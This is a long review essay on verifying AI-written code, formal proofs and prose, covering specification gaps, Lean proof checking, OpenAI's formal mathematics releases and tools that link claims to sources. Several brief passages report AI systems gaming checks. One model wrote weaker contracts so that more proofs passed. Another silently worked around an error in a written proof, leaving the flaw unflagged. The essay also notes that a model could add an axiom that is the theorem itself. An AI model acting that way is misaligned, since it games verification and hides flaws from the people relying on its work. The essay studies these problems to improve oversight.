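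Evidence from public repositories is less clear. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of 33,596 pull requests that coding agents submitted to popular projects had no recorded review, though a maintainer can read a change without recording a review. In AI research projects, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap. AI-written code may also take more rounds to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites Zhong and colleagues, who found 11.8% more review rounds for AI-generated code across 278,790 conversations.

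### Four forms of specification

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) ranks forms of specification by how much of a program's behaviour they cover, from single examples to complete descriptions.

| Form | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | A developer or a model | Anyone who can judge an example | Errors on the inputs in the tests | Little per test, but many tests |
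| Run-time contracts | A developer or a model | A programmer | Violations on any input the program meets in use | Extra running time, and failures that surface during use |
| Logical contracts | A specialist or a model | Someone who can read logical notation | Violations on any possible input | A proof, often after many attempts |
| Domain-specific languages | Experts build the language, and users write in it | The user | Coding errors, because a compiler generates the code | A large setup cost |

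A test for a sorting function might supply [3, 1, 2] and expect [1, 2, 3]. It shows nothing about any other list.

A run-time contract is a condition that the program evaluates whenever it runs, such as "no element of the output is larger than the next one". It covers inputs that nobody thought to test, but it reveals a bug only when an input triggers it, which may happen while a customer is using the program. Lahiri reports that model-written contracts caught one in eight of the real bugs in Defects4J, a collection of bugs from large Java projects.

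Programmers can also put such conditions between the steps of a program. In a sort that repeatedly picks the smallest remaining element, the first five elements should be in their final places after five rounds. A failed condition helps locate the fault, which usually lies between that condition and the last one that held.

A logical contract specifies what must hold for every possible input, and is written in a language such as Dafny, or Verus for Rust programs. A program called a verifier tries to prove that the code meets the contract before the code runs. The verifier usually needs hints that a person or a model has to write, such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on every pass through a loop.

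In a domain-specific language, the specification determines the program. Database queries work similarly. A user writes `ORDER BY date`, and the database handles the sorting. This approach works only for tasks the language covers.

### Demanding too little, and too much

Even a proof covers only what the specification demands. Suppose a developer wants a function that sorts a list of whole numbers and writes this contract in Dafny:

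`ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |result| ==> result[i] <= result[j]`

The contract requires only that each number in the result be no larger than any number after it. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this contract, because an empty list has no numbers to compare. The verifier will accept the function, and the proof will be valid. The contract omits the second condition in McConnell and colleagues' sorting checker, which is that the output must contain the same elements as the input.

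The obvious repairs don't go far enough. If the developer adds that the result must be as long as the input, a function can return [0, 0, 0] for [3, 1, 2]. If they also require every number in either list to appear somewhere in the other, a function can turn [2, 1, 2] into [1, 1, 2]. The contract has to require that each number appear equally often in both lists. Dafny can express this with multisets, which are collections that count repeats:

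`ensures multiset(result) == multiset(input)`

With both lines in place, each list of whole numbers has exactly one acceptable output. But if the list held customer orders sorted by date, the contract would allow two orders from the same day to appear in either sequence. It also doesn't limit how long the function may take.

Experts have also missed gaps in specifications. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification that GPT-4 wrote for a function returning the elements two lists share. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to appear in both lists, without duplicates, but it did not require the result to include every shared element, so a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. Changing one "implies" to "if and only if" fixed the specification.

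An automatic test exposed that flaw. The test takes an input with a known right output, alters the output, and checks whether the specification rejects the altered version. For the sorting function, a developer could start from [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2, 3] and alter the output to [], [1, 2], [1, 1, 3] and [3, 1, 2]. The first contract rejects only the last of these, while the repaired one rejects all four. Nobody has to write the sorting function first. In the evaluation that Lahiri describes, such tests found three mislabelled and two inconsistent specifications that human labellers had missed. The method depends on having right outputs to start from, and on alterations that resemble the mistakes that people and models really make. (Lahiri calls a specification "sound" if it accepts all correct behaviour and "complete" if it rejects all incorrect behaviour, which is the reverse of how the two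 words apply to a check.)

Tests can also be too strict and reject correct code. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified uses tests to judge models' fixes for reported problems in real software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark, covering problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The rate of flawed tests is probably lower among the unaudited problems, which models solved more often. OpenAI later found flaws in about 30% of the tasks in a related benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Some of those tasks were too strict, and others were vague or misleading.

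A false alarm of this kind wastes the time a team spends investigating it. It may also lead a coding agent that revises its work until the tests pass to turn a correct change into a wrong one.

### Asking people to confirm the specification

People who would struggle with a logical contract can often judge an example. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a tool that relies on this. A user describes a function, and a model writes several candidate programs and several tests. The tool runs every test on every program and picks the test that divides the programs most evenly. The user decides whether a correct program should pass that test, and the tool discards the programs whose results don't match the user's answer. If two of five programs pass the test and three fail, either answer removes at least two.

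One request was for a function that accepts two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the user to decide whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. Answering no settles a question the user may not have considered when writing the request.

Fifteen people, nine of them academics, tried TiCoder on three short Python tasks. For each task, they had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. With an ordinary assistant, they saw all five programs at once. With TiCoder, they first judged two tests and then usually chose among the three or four programs left. They were right 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% without it, and they reported much less mental effort with TiCoder. They took 284 seconds with it and 328 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

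The shorter list explains little of the improvement, because a random pick would be right 20% of the time with five programs and at most 33% with three. Judging the tests probably made people more aware of what the program had to do. But they still had to read or run the remaining programs, so the study shows that tests can make reading code more accurate, not that they can replace it.

In another version of TiCoder, users had to type the right output themselves, and their accuracy was 64%, not significantly better than with the ordinary assistant. One test asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. After a mistake like this, the tool discards the correct program. The researchers chose tasks in which each test would rule out at least one wrong program,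 so tests in ordinary use may be less helpful.

*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system that checks programs in Ansible, a language for setting up remote computers. Astrogator expresses the user's request as a formal specification, written in a query language that reads much like English, and asks the user to confirm it. A verifier then checks everything the generated program could do against the confirmed specification.

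Some errors in this field are hard to see in the code. Installing the Python package numpy system-wide takes a different tool and package name on Debian than on Red Hat, and many generated programs used the wrong one. Other programs found the line to replace by matching a variable's name at its start, such as `key`, so they would also have overwritten a line starting with `keys`.

On 21 tasks, Astrogator verified correct code in 83% of cases and identified incorrect code in 92%. If users reject all unverified code, the false-alarm rate is 17% and the detection rate is at least 92%. These percentages don't measure whether users would notice that a query was wrong. A request to "create a file" at some location leaves out the file's owner, permissions and contents, and the query may leave them out too. Setup also takes a lot of work, since the researchers had to build a query language and a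 formal model of Ansible before they could check anything.

### How much current models can prove

Models increasingly write the proofs that logical contracts need. How well they do depends on what a benchmark gives them. *P³* (2026) distinguishes benchmarks that supply the specification and the code, so that the model writes only the proof, from those in which the model must also write the code, or both the code and the specification.

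In DafnyBench, a model only has to supply the proof hints missing from existing Dafny programs. The best success rate in the original study was about 68%, and the strongest model in a later test of newer models reached about 89%, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). The system in *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026), which revises failed attempts using the verifier's feedback, then completed 725 of the 782 programs, or 92.7%.

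The gap between writing code and proving it correct was much wider on VeriContest, a set of 946 programming problems in Rust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) quotes the benchmark team's results for GPT-5.5. The model wrote correct code from the description for 92% of the problems, but completed the proof for only 14% when given both the specification and correct code. These are early results on a benchmark published in May 2026, and scores on proof tasks have been rising quickly.

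A high score on a task that supplies the specification doesn't show whether a model can write one that matches what the user wants. When models also write the contracts, the number of proofs passed can be misleading. In the study of verified C programs, one model passed more proofs while writing contracts that required less of the code. Breen and colleagues also found that verification success and run-time test success measure different things.

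Proofs also take more computation. Hickey (2026), in *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents*, cites measurements on five Rust components. Asking an agent to specify and verify its own code took more computation on all five, up to 2.89 times as much, but less than 1.4 times as much on three of them. The measurements come from one model with three runs per condition, and they exclude the time people spend reading the specifications.

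### Giving the model a contract before or after it fails

A team that checks a model's programs against a contract has to decide when to show the model that contract. *Executable but Wrong* (Ding, 2026) tested this with programs in Strudel, a language for writing music as code. A request might specify a tempo, a kick drum on every quarter of a cycle, and four bass notes per cycle within a certain range. Ding's checker runs the program and compares the notes it produces with a contract that lists these requirements. Listeners judge whether the music is good. Of the 4,000 programs that four models wrote, 81% compiled but only 16% met every requirement.

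In a separate experiment, models that saw only the request met the contract on 23.17% of first attempts. When they also saw a correct contract, the rate fell to 18.67%. Ding's explanation is that the requests already stated the requirements, so the contract added no new information and required the models to reconcile two notations. The experiment did not test this explanation. A contract might still help when a request leaves out requirements.

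The contract was more useful after a program failed. The checker could report, for example, that the first kick drum came an eighth of a cycle late, identify the code responsible, and list the requirements the program already met. On 600 failing programs, GLM-5.2 repaired 16% with this feedback and 5% with only a general failure message. DeepSeek V4 Pro repaired 19% and 4%, respectively.

Ding also reduced the number of model calls by 79%, from 1,493 to 318, by trying fixed rules first. The rules made simple repairs, such as moving a note back into range, and the system called a model only if they failed. The saving depends heavily on the test programs, because 936 of the 1,200 had artificial faults, and the rules repaired all of these without a model. On 126 programs based on experts' requests, the rules and model together did slightly worse than the model alone, though the difference could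 be due to chance.

### Should people read only specifications?

Hickey argues that people should check software against a specification instead of reading the code. In his proposal, an agent writes the code and a proof, a small trusted program checks the proof, and people treat the code as they now treat the machine code that a compiler produces. In his illustrative example, the reviewer reads 15 changed lines of specification, but not the 350 lines of code or the 1,200 lines of proof. If people had to read the code as well, verification would only add to their work. Hickey estimates that his approach would cut the attention that review needs by more than 90%.

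The comparison with compilers is imperfect because a program already determines what its machine code must do, while a specification usually leaves much of the behavior unspecified. An agent could regenerate the sorting function for customer orders, prove it correct again, and still change the sequence of same-day entries, even if another program relied on that sequence. Hickey's proposal allows separate specifications for running time and memory, but somebody has to think of each property that matters.

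Other researchers expect the bottleneck to move to the specification. Lahiri calls validating specifications the central problem, because only the user knows what they wanted. The architect in Stolze and Strässle's study estimated that two-thirds of the time already goes into refining specifications. Another participant worried about code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why", a problem that a proof would not fix. Letting a model translate requests into specifications doesn't look safe yet. When Ding had a model turn 600 requests into contracts, 96% of the results could run, but only 8% had the intended meaning.

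The main methods proposed for keeping specification review manageable are input/output examples, seeded bugs and plain-language translations. Hickey includes all three but gives no detection rates for them.

Seeding bugs means deliberately introducing errors into the code and checking whether the proof fails. If somebody changes the sorting function to drop its last element, the first contract above should still hold, which shows that the contract is too weak. This test is automatic and good at finding such gaps. But a proof can also fail because its hints no longer match the changed code, even if the specification would allow the bug. The specification may therefore be weaker than it appears, even when every seeded bug makes the proof fail. Seeding bugs also can't expose a requirement that both the code and the specification omit, because there is no code to break.

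Hickey also proposes a check for contradictory conditions, since every program satisfies a contract whose conditions no input can meet. The system has to produce at least one input that meets the conditions and an output that satisfies the contract. The faulty sorting contract would pass this check because its conditions are too weak rather than contradictory.

Concrete examples have better support, because they helped people choose the right program in the TiCoder study. In Hickey's version, a separate agent derives inputs and outputs from the original request, and the system proves that the specification requires those outputs. The faulty sorting contract would fail, since it doesn't require [3, 1, 2] to become [1, 2, 3]. But as with the test situations for logic puzzles, an agent can write examples that fit the wrong specification if it misreads the request or doesn't know a rule left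 unstated in it.

Zietsman (2026) found that such gaps in knowledge can be large. Four AI reviewers checked five functions that broke rules from fields such as aviation and medicine, without being told the rules. In all five of its runs, every reviewer missed an error about which medical codes can serve as a main diagnosis. Another function had two values for aircraft fuel reserves swapped, and Claude stated in every run that the swapped values were the official rule. Executable examples caught all five errors, but Zietsman wrote them with the errors in mind, so this result is weak evidence of how well examples written in advance would do. The reviewers' failures suggest that somebody who knows the rule has to supply it.

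Translating the specification back into plain language has the least evidence behind it. As with database queries, the translation should follow fixed rules, because a model might wrongly describe the faulty contract as "returns the input in sorted order". Even with an accurate translation, such as "each number is no larger than the next", the reader must notice what is missing. Hickey has planned an experiment on how well people and models understand specifications, but has not reported results.

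### A change to 189 files that nobody read

*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a large change made without human code review. The software was a coding assistant with about 718,000 lines of code, which Abenhaïm had written and maintained. It had always relied on a panel staying open while an AI request was running. The change was meant to let users close the panel and reopen it later without losing or repeating any of the response. No existing test described this behaviour.

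An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a specification and checked it against the existing code in 14 rounds, making about 85 corrections (about 25 of these are estimates because some records were lost). It then wrote the new code and checked it against the finished specification in 17 more rounds, making 116 corrections. Each round was a fresh session of the same agent. Abenhaïm stopped after two rounds in a row found nothing, and only then ran the program. It worked the first time, the existing tests still passed, and about thirty later sessions revealed no bugs. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430 in model use.

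The rounds of checking removed many errors, but the number of corrections in a round did not reliably indicate how many errors remained. The fifth round of code checking made only two corrections, but the eighth made 13. The fifteenth made 10, after five rounds of three or four each. Two rounds in which the same agent found nothing to correct are therefore modest evidence that the code matched the specification, and they cannot show that the specification was right. Thirty sessions without a bug are consistent with a true rate of up to about one faulty session in ten.

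Abenhaïm only skimmed the first version of the specification, so the case doesn't test Hickey's proposal that people should read specifications carefully in place of code. It shows that an agent's repeated checks, followed by ordinary use, were enough to produce a working change once. Abenhaïm's company sells the agent, and nobody outside the company can inspect the code. The $2,430 figure leaves out Abenhaïm's own time, and nobody attempted the same change by another method, so we can't tell whether the specification saved any work.

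## Machine-checked mathematical proofs

A mathematician can have a proof checked much as a developer can have a program checked against a logical contract. In software called a proof assistant, someone writes definitions, a theorem and a proof in a formal language, and the computer checks the proof. All the recent cases below use the proof assistant Lean. Once Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to follow the argument to know that the formal theorem holds, but someone still has to check that the formal theorem is the one people care about.

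### How the kernel checks a proof

Here is a small theorem in Lean, with its proof:

`theorem back_again (n : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ n) : (n - 1) + 1 = n := Nat.sub_add_cancel h`

The part before `:=` is the statement that if a natural number n (0, 1, 2 and so on) is at least 1, then subtracting 1 from n and adding it back gives n. The assumption that n is at least 1 is named h. The part after `:=` is the proof, which cites a theorem from Lean's library: if m ≤ n, then (n − m) + m = n.

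The kernel is the small program that checks every Lean proof. Here it substitutes 1 for m in the library theorem, then checks that h is exactly the assumption the theorem needs and that the result matches the statement being proved. If any step fails, it rejects the proof.

A research proof can contain a huge number of such steps, and neither people nor models write them all out. They write short commands called tactics, which run programs that search for the missing steps. Those programs are large and can have bugs, but the kernel checks the steps they produce, so a bug in a tactic can't get a false theorem accepted. The arrangement is that of a certifying algorithm, with the detailed proof as the witness and the kernel as the checker. One project listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, relies on it to take contributions from AI agents that nobody trusts, because the kernel re-checks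 each one. (A kernel can have bugs too, so careful teams run a second, independently written one.)

### What the reader still has to check

The kernel's approval leaves four things open.

- The theorem statement. The assumptions might be stronger than those in the informal claim, or the conclusion weaker.
- The definitions beneath it. A theorem about "smooth solutions" is about whatever the file defines as a smooth solution, and that definition may rest on a dozen others.
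- The axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs three standard ones. A model could add another, and in the worst case the new axiom is the theorem itself.
- Steps left unproved. Writing `sorry` in place of a proof makes Lean give a warning and carry on as if the step were done.

A machine can do most of the checking for the last two. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and a `sorry` anywhere in its dependencies shows up in the list. When OpenAI published ten formal proofs in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that the "sorry" count was zero. That count rules out gaps in the proofs but doesn't show whether the statements are right. According to Lean's site, the organisers of a public benchmark for formal proofs likewise have new problems carefully reviewed before adding them, and use a tool to check submitted solutions.

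Someone who knows the mathematics and can read Lean has to check the statements and definitions, and small mistakes are easy to miss. Subtraction on natural numbers is a well-known source of them. Natural numbers can't be negative, so Lean gives 0 whenever the result would be, and 0 − 1 is 0. Without the assumption h, the theorem above is false, because at n = 0 the left side is (0 − 1) + 1 = 1. A model asked whether (n − 1) + 1 always equals n could therefore return a Lean-checked counterexample, even though the equation always holds in ordinary arithmetic.

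The same convention can make an empty claim look like a guarantee. Suppose a bank wants proof that no withdrawal leaves an account overdrawn, and a model writes this as `balance - withdrawal ≥ 0` with both amounts as natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof, since withdrawing £80 from £50 leaves 0 under this convention. The theorem holds however badly the bank's software behaves. If the model had used integers, which include negatives, the proof would have failed.

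Contradictory assumptions cause a different problem, because in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. Lean will accept a proof of the theorem "for every real number x whose square is negative, x = 7", and also a proof that every such x is not 7. Neither theorem is informative, because no real number has a negative square. The contradiction is obvious here, but in a real theorem it may be between the third assumption and a definition in another file.

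Hickey's check for contradictory software contracts, which is to request one example that meets all the assumptions, also works here. For the first theorem, n = 1 meets them, but nobody can supply an x for the second. In some research, though, whether any example exists is the hard question.

Models probably can't yet do this translation reliably without supervision, if Ding's poor results with music contracts are a guide. Mathematicians' shared library of definitions should help, but they also leave some assumptions for readers to fill in.

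### A true theorem and a different paper

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million award. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the announced result is that a smooth flow can break down, or "blow up", after a finite time. OpenAI published both a paper in ordinary mathematical prose and a Lean proof.

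Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written and Lean proofs and found a mismatch. They first show how this can happen with a school-level example, the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof, which factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for that argument in Lean. At x = 0 the faulty factorisation gives −1, while the expression is 1. The model returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so Lean accepted it without detecting the error in the written proof.

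They attribute this to how such systems work. The model revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and the kernel checks only whether the code proves the theorem. If the written argument has a gap, the model has to work around it, and nothing in the process alerts the reader to the gap.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, one lemma bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest Lean version needs m + 5, so it assumes more and is a weaker result. Elsewhere, the Lean version differs from the paper in both the bound and the argument for it.

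These differences don't cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof works with the weaker lemma. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. The risk is that a mathematician will build on the paper's four-derivative lemma, believing that a computer has checked it. To protect that reader, referees would have to check the paper in the ordinary way, and Bastounis and colleagues describe their own comparison as delicate and very time-consuming. GPT-6 Astra pointed out each of the two mismatches in a little over three minutes, but the prompts had already named the lemma or the bound and said that something might be wrong with it.

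The same paper gives a theoretical argument that faithful translation is harder than the halting problem, because resolving an ambiguity in a text can require solving an arbitrarily hard mathematical question. So no method can work for every text. The argument has little bearing on a particular paper, because the writer can remove ambiguities or name the Lean theorem beside each lemma.

### A true theorem and a different problem

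In October OpenAI announced results on another Millennium Prize Problem, which concerns Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. The prize requires a proof that the theory exists in a rigorous sense and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI claimed to have proved the existence part. Five physicists kept the 1,147-page proof private while they examined it, then released the Lean code with an assessment.

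Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University and a persistent critic of hype in physics, argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", meaning that a sequence of approximations has some limit. The official problem description excludes weak existence unless the proof also establishes properties of that limit, such as the mass gap, and Woit says OpenAI proved nothing comparable. If he is right, the theorem doesn't count towards the prize even if every step of the proof is valid.

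The physicists' assessments don't settle this. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit describes their work on pure Yang–Mills theory as mainly a check that the Lean statement agrees with the claims in the manuscript. That check is necessary, and Bastounis and colleagues found it inadequate in the Navier–Stokes case. But the manuscript's claims can agree with the Lean statement and still differ from the problem the prize committee set. Somebody has to compare the Lean statement, the manuscript and the original problem with one another.

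### What formalisation costs

Before models could help, formalising a major proof took years. Thomas Hales started a project in 2003 to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and his team finished it in 2014. Formal proofs were still rare in late 2025. *Formalization of Erdős problems* counted over 1,100 problems on a website of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. About 40% had been solved, but only 17 (roughly 4% of the solved ones) had a formal solution. About 240 had at least a formal statement.

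Models have sharply cut the time formalisation takes. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, by OpenAI's account, its model spent about 88 hours finding the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 on formalisation and verification, so the formal check added about a fifth to the running time. OpenAI published ten more results in August, with a written version that fills 249 pages. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that the project's records show a week of elapsed time for them. Elapsed time is a poor measure of cost because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Neither figure includes the time people spent checking statements.

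A proof's author doesn't have to produce the formal version. After OpenAI's model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about distances between points, an independent programmer published a Lean proof of the counterexample in a repository, plby's *Erdos90*.

Definitions take work to set up, but new theorems can reuse them. Lean's main library, Mathlib, already has the definitions for much of university mathematics. Problems on the public benchmark should need little more than Mathlib and perhaps a page of extra definitions. In a field that Mathlib doesn't cover, somebody has to write the definitions first, and every careful reader of the theorem has to read them.

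### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. They form 372 families, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that each family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive public service for hard questions.

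Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. If each family has one main result, about 156 families have a formal proof and 216 don't. A mathematician who wants to rely on one of the 156 can concentrate on checking the statement and its definitions, while a referee needs to check the whole proof for the others.

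OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI says it found the error in an internal audit, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other reports credit outside experts. The company also revised fourteen manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims, clarifying assumptions and updating a citation.

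*New Math from OpenAI*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that the three withdrawn manuscripts had no formal proofs. One would expect this, since a kernel catches sign errors inside an argument, but it is weak evidence that formalisation worked. All three withdrawals trace back to one error, and 58% of the main results were unformalised, so a single error would fall among the unformalised results more often than not even if the Lean proofs were worthless. The better reason to trust the formal proofs is that the kernel checks every step.

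Press accounts don't establish whether any of the fourteen revised manuscripts had formal versions. If any did, a faulty written proof beside a valid Lean proof would be another case like Navier–Stokes, and a correction to the claim itself might mean that the formal statement had been wrong too.

OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs, but progress is hard to judge from outside. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the share of work with formal proofs as 42%, which may be the October figure. Coverage also seems to vary by field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a leading Lean user, looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found seven relevant and only one verified in Lean.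 At a rate of 42%, about thirteen of the thirty would have had formal proofs.

People disagree about how many errors remain. Thezvi argues that the model's checking must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and they have found few. But he was writing soon after the release, and each subject has few qualified readers. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae reports that his concern is the proofs without a Lean version. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which would show how selective the release was.

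Verification takes more work from human readers than from the model, which spends three hours per result. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, of the University of Connecticut, found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Alex Townsend, of Cornell, told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Readers could then have started with the papers that are easiest to check while OpenAI continued to formalise the rest. Instead, they had to sort the papers themselves, and an expert could spend days refereeing a proof that OpenAI's own model might have rejected while trying to formalise it.

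### Novelty, importance and understanding

Checking a proof with a kernel doesn't establish whether the theorem is new. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The solutions were already in the literature, and GPT-5 had in effect done a good literature search. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution, according to a report reposted on SoylentNews. The announcement would still have been wrong if every solution had come with a valid Lean proof, because checking for novelty takes a literature search.

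People also have to judge whether a result is important. Some of the October results impressed experts at once. Alex Kontorovich, of Rutgers University, wrote that the result on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human author a Fields Medal. Others looked so specialised that several mathematicians suspected the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, had posed the questions. A model that can choose its own questions can produce any number of correct but unimportant theorems.

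The most serious complaint is that a machine-checked proof may not help mathematicians understand the result. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved and could not make sense of the paper. He told her that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Her account appears in Superinteressante's *Matematicalipse*. Mathematicians read proofs partly for methods they can use elsewhere, and a certificate that the theorem is true doesn't supply those. In *Slopocalypse*, Woit calls solved problems a proxy for what matters in mathematics, which is new understanding.

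An unreadable proof that a kernel accepts may be enough for someone who only needs the result, such as an engineer using a bound on an algorithm's running time. A mathematician who wants to know why the result holds also needs an explanation, and the formal code can be a starting point for one. Within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release, other groups had set AI agents to write explanations from it. Like the Navier–Stokes paper, those explanations need to be compared with the code line by line.

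## Dividing text into claims and linking them to sources

Most of what people ask models to write is ordinary prose, such as a summary or a briefing, which no interpreter or proof kernel can check. The usual way to check such prose is to divide it into separate claims, rewrite each one so that it makes sense alone, attach evidence to it, and judge whether the evidence supports it. A person can do any of these steps, but models now often do all four.

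### Two sentences about a clinic

Suppose a model writes this (invented) summary for a health manager:

> Northgate Clinic began sending text-message reminders in March 2025. Missed appointments there fell from 400 to 300 over the following year, so the reminders prevented about a hundred of them.

The summary makes separate claims about when the reminders began, how much missed appointments fell, and what the reminders achieved. The claim about the fall is unclear on its own, because "there" and "the following year" no longer identify a clinic or a year. A checker that searches for it might find another clinic's figures. To stand alone, it has to read something like "Missed appointments at Northgate Clinic fell from 400 in the year to March 2025 to 300 in the year to March 2026."

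Even if the clinic's announcement confirms the start date and its records confirm both totals, the conclusion can be wrong. If the clinic stopped opening on Saturdays and its appointments fell from 4,000 to 3,000, then patients missed one in ten in both years, and the reminders may have prevented none. A checker catches this only if it treats the conclusion as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. If it keeps the second sentence whole, it may accept it because the records support the numbers. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that its own system repeatedly made this error and tended to accept multi-part statements on partial evidence.

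Dividing the summary into claims also can't show what the summary leaves out. The two sentences omit the fall in total appointments, so none of the claims taken from them will include it. One way to find omissions is to divide the source as well. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a tool for asking questions about research papers, a model extracts claims from both the papers and the answer. The tool matches the two lists and uses red cards to show relevant claims that the answer omitted.

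### Letting software fill in the figures

Numbers are the easiest claims to link, because each one can come from a single place in a table. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) presented SymGen, a method for making such links. The model receives the data in JSON, a text format that gives every value a label. To mention a value, the model writes a pointer to its label, such as `{{ visitor.city }}`, and ordinary software replaces the pointer with the value, such as "Portland". A reader who hovers over the word sees which field it came from. Pointers can also contain sums, such as the total points from two quarters of a basketball game.

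The copying is then reliable, but the model can still point to the wrong field. In a check of summaries of 20 basketball games, more than 99% of the pointers were right, even though each game has hundreds of fields and many hold the same number. A simple program that searched the finished text for matching values and linked them was right less than half the time.

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so some of the results are dated. Short biographies written with pointers were about as good as ordinary ones when the model had examples to follow, while the basketball summaries were usually slightly worse. On 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 gave 30 acceptable answers in plain text but only 21 with pointers. GPT-4 gave 30 in plain text and 28 with pointers. Some answers failed because their pointers had faulty syntax and the software could not fill them in.

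Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether pointers help people check a text. They took five correct game summaries and made three faulty versions of each by replacing one pointer with another whose value differed by at most two. Sixty people recruited online each judged whether four summaries agreed with the table of statistics, and a timer recorded how long each decision took. Two of the four summaries had visible pointers and two did not, and each summary had an even chance of being faulty.

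People took 1.98 minutes with pointers and 2.50 without, so c, the checking time, fell by about 20%. They also felt slightly more confident and found the task easier. The study found no difference in d, the rate at which people detected errors, but with only about 60 faulty summaries judged in each condition, it could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points.

The planted errors also suited the method. Each was a swapped reference, so readers who hovered over the number saw a label that didn't match the sentence. In the practice round, for example, the text credited a player with 38 points, but the label showed that 38 was his team's three-point shooting percentage. How researchers choose planted errors affects any trial of this kind. Pointers help much less with mistakes in the surrounding words. If the clinic summary had pointers for 400 and 300, the numbers would be right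 and easy to trace, but "so the reminders prevented" would be just as doubtful.

Many figures in a report are calculated from several values, so linking a figure to one data field isn't enough. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example in which a chatbot analysed visits to a shopping site. The chatbot reported that between adding an item to the cart and starting the checkout, "31.30% of users abandon their sessions". It had taken the 67.3% of mobile visitors from South Africa who added an item and subtracted the 36% who reached the checkout. Most readers would probably take the result as the share of people with an item in their cart who gave up, which was about 47%.

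Their tool records each step of the analysis in a table and links every figure in the answer to the steps that produced it. A reader who hovers over "31.30%" sees the filters, the sequence of events and the subtraction, without having to read code. In two online experiments with 90 people each, participants saw claims with these links, with the code, or with no explanation. When all the claims were right, people rated them as more accurate with links than with no explanation. When some were wrong, people rated the wrong ones as less accurate with links than with code or no explanation. Both effects are desirable, but people can give a claim a lower rating without rejecting it, so the results don't give a detection rate. Each version also had only about 30 readers per experiment. Two of the researchers work for a company, Adaptive Machines.

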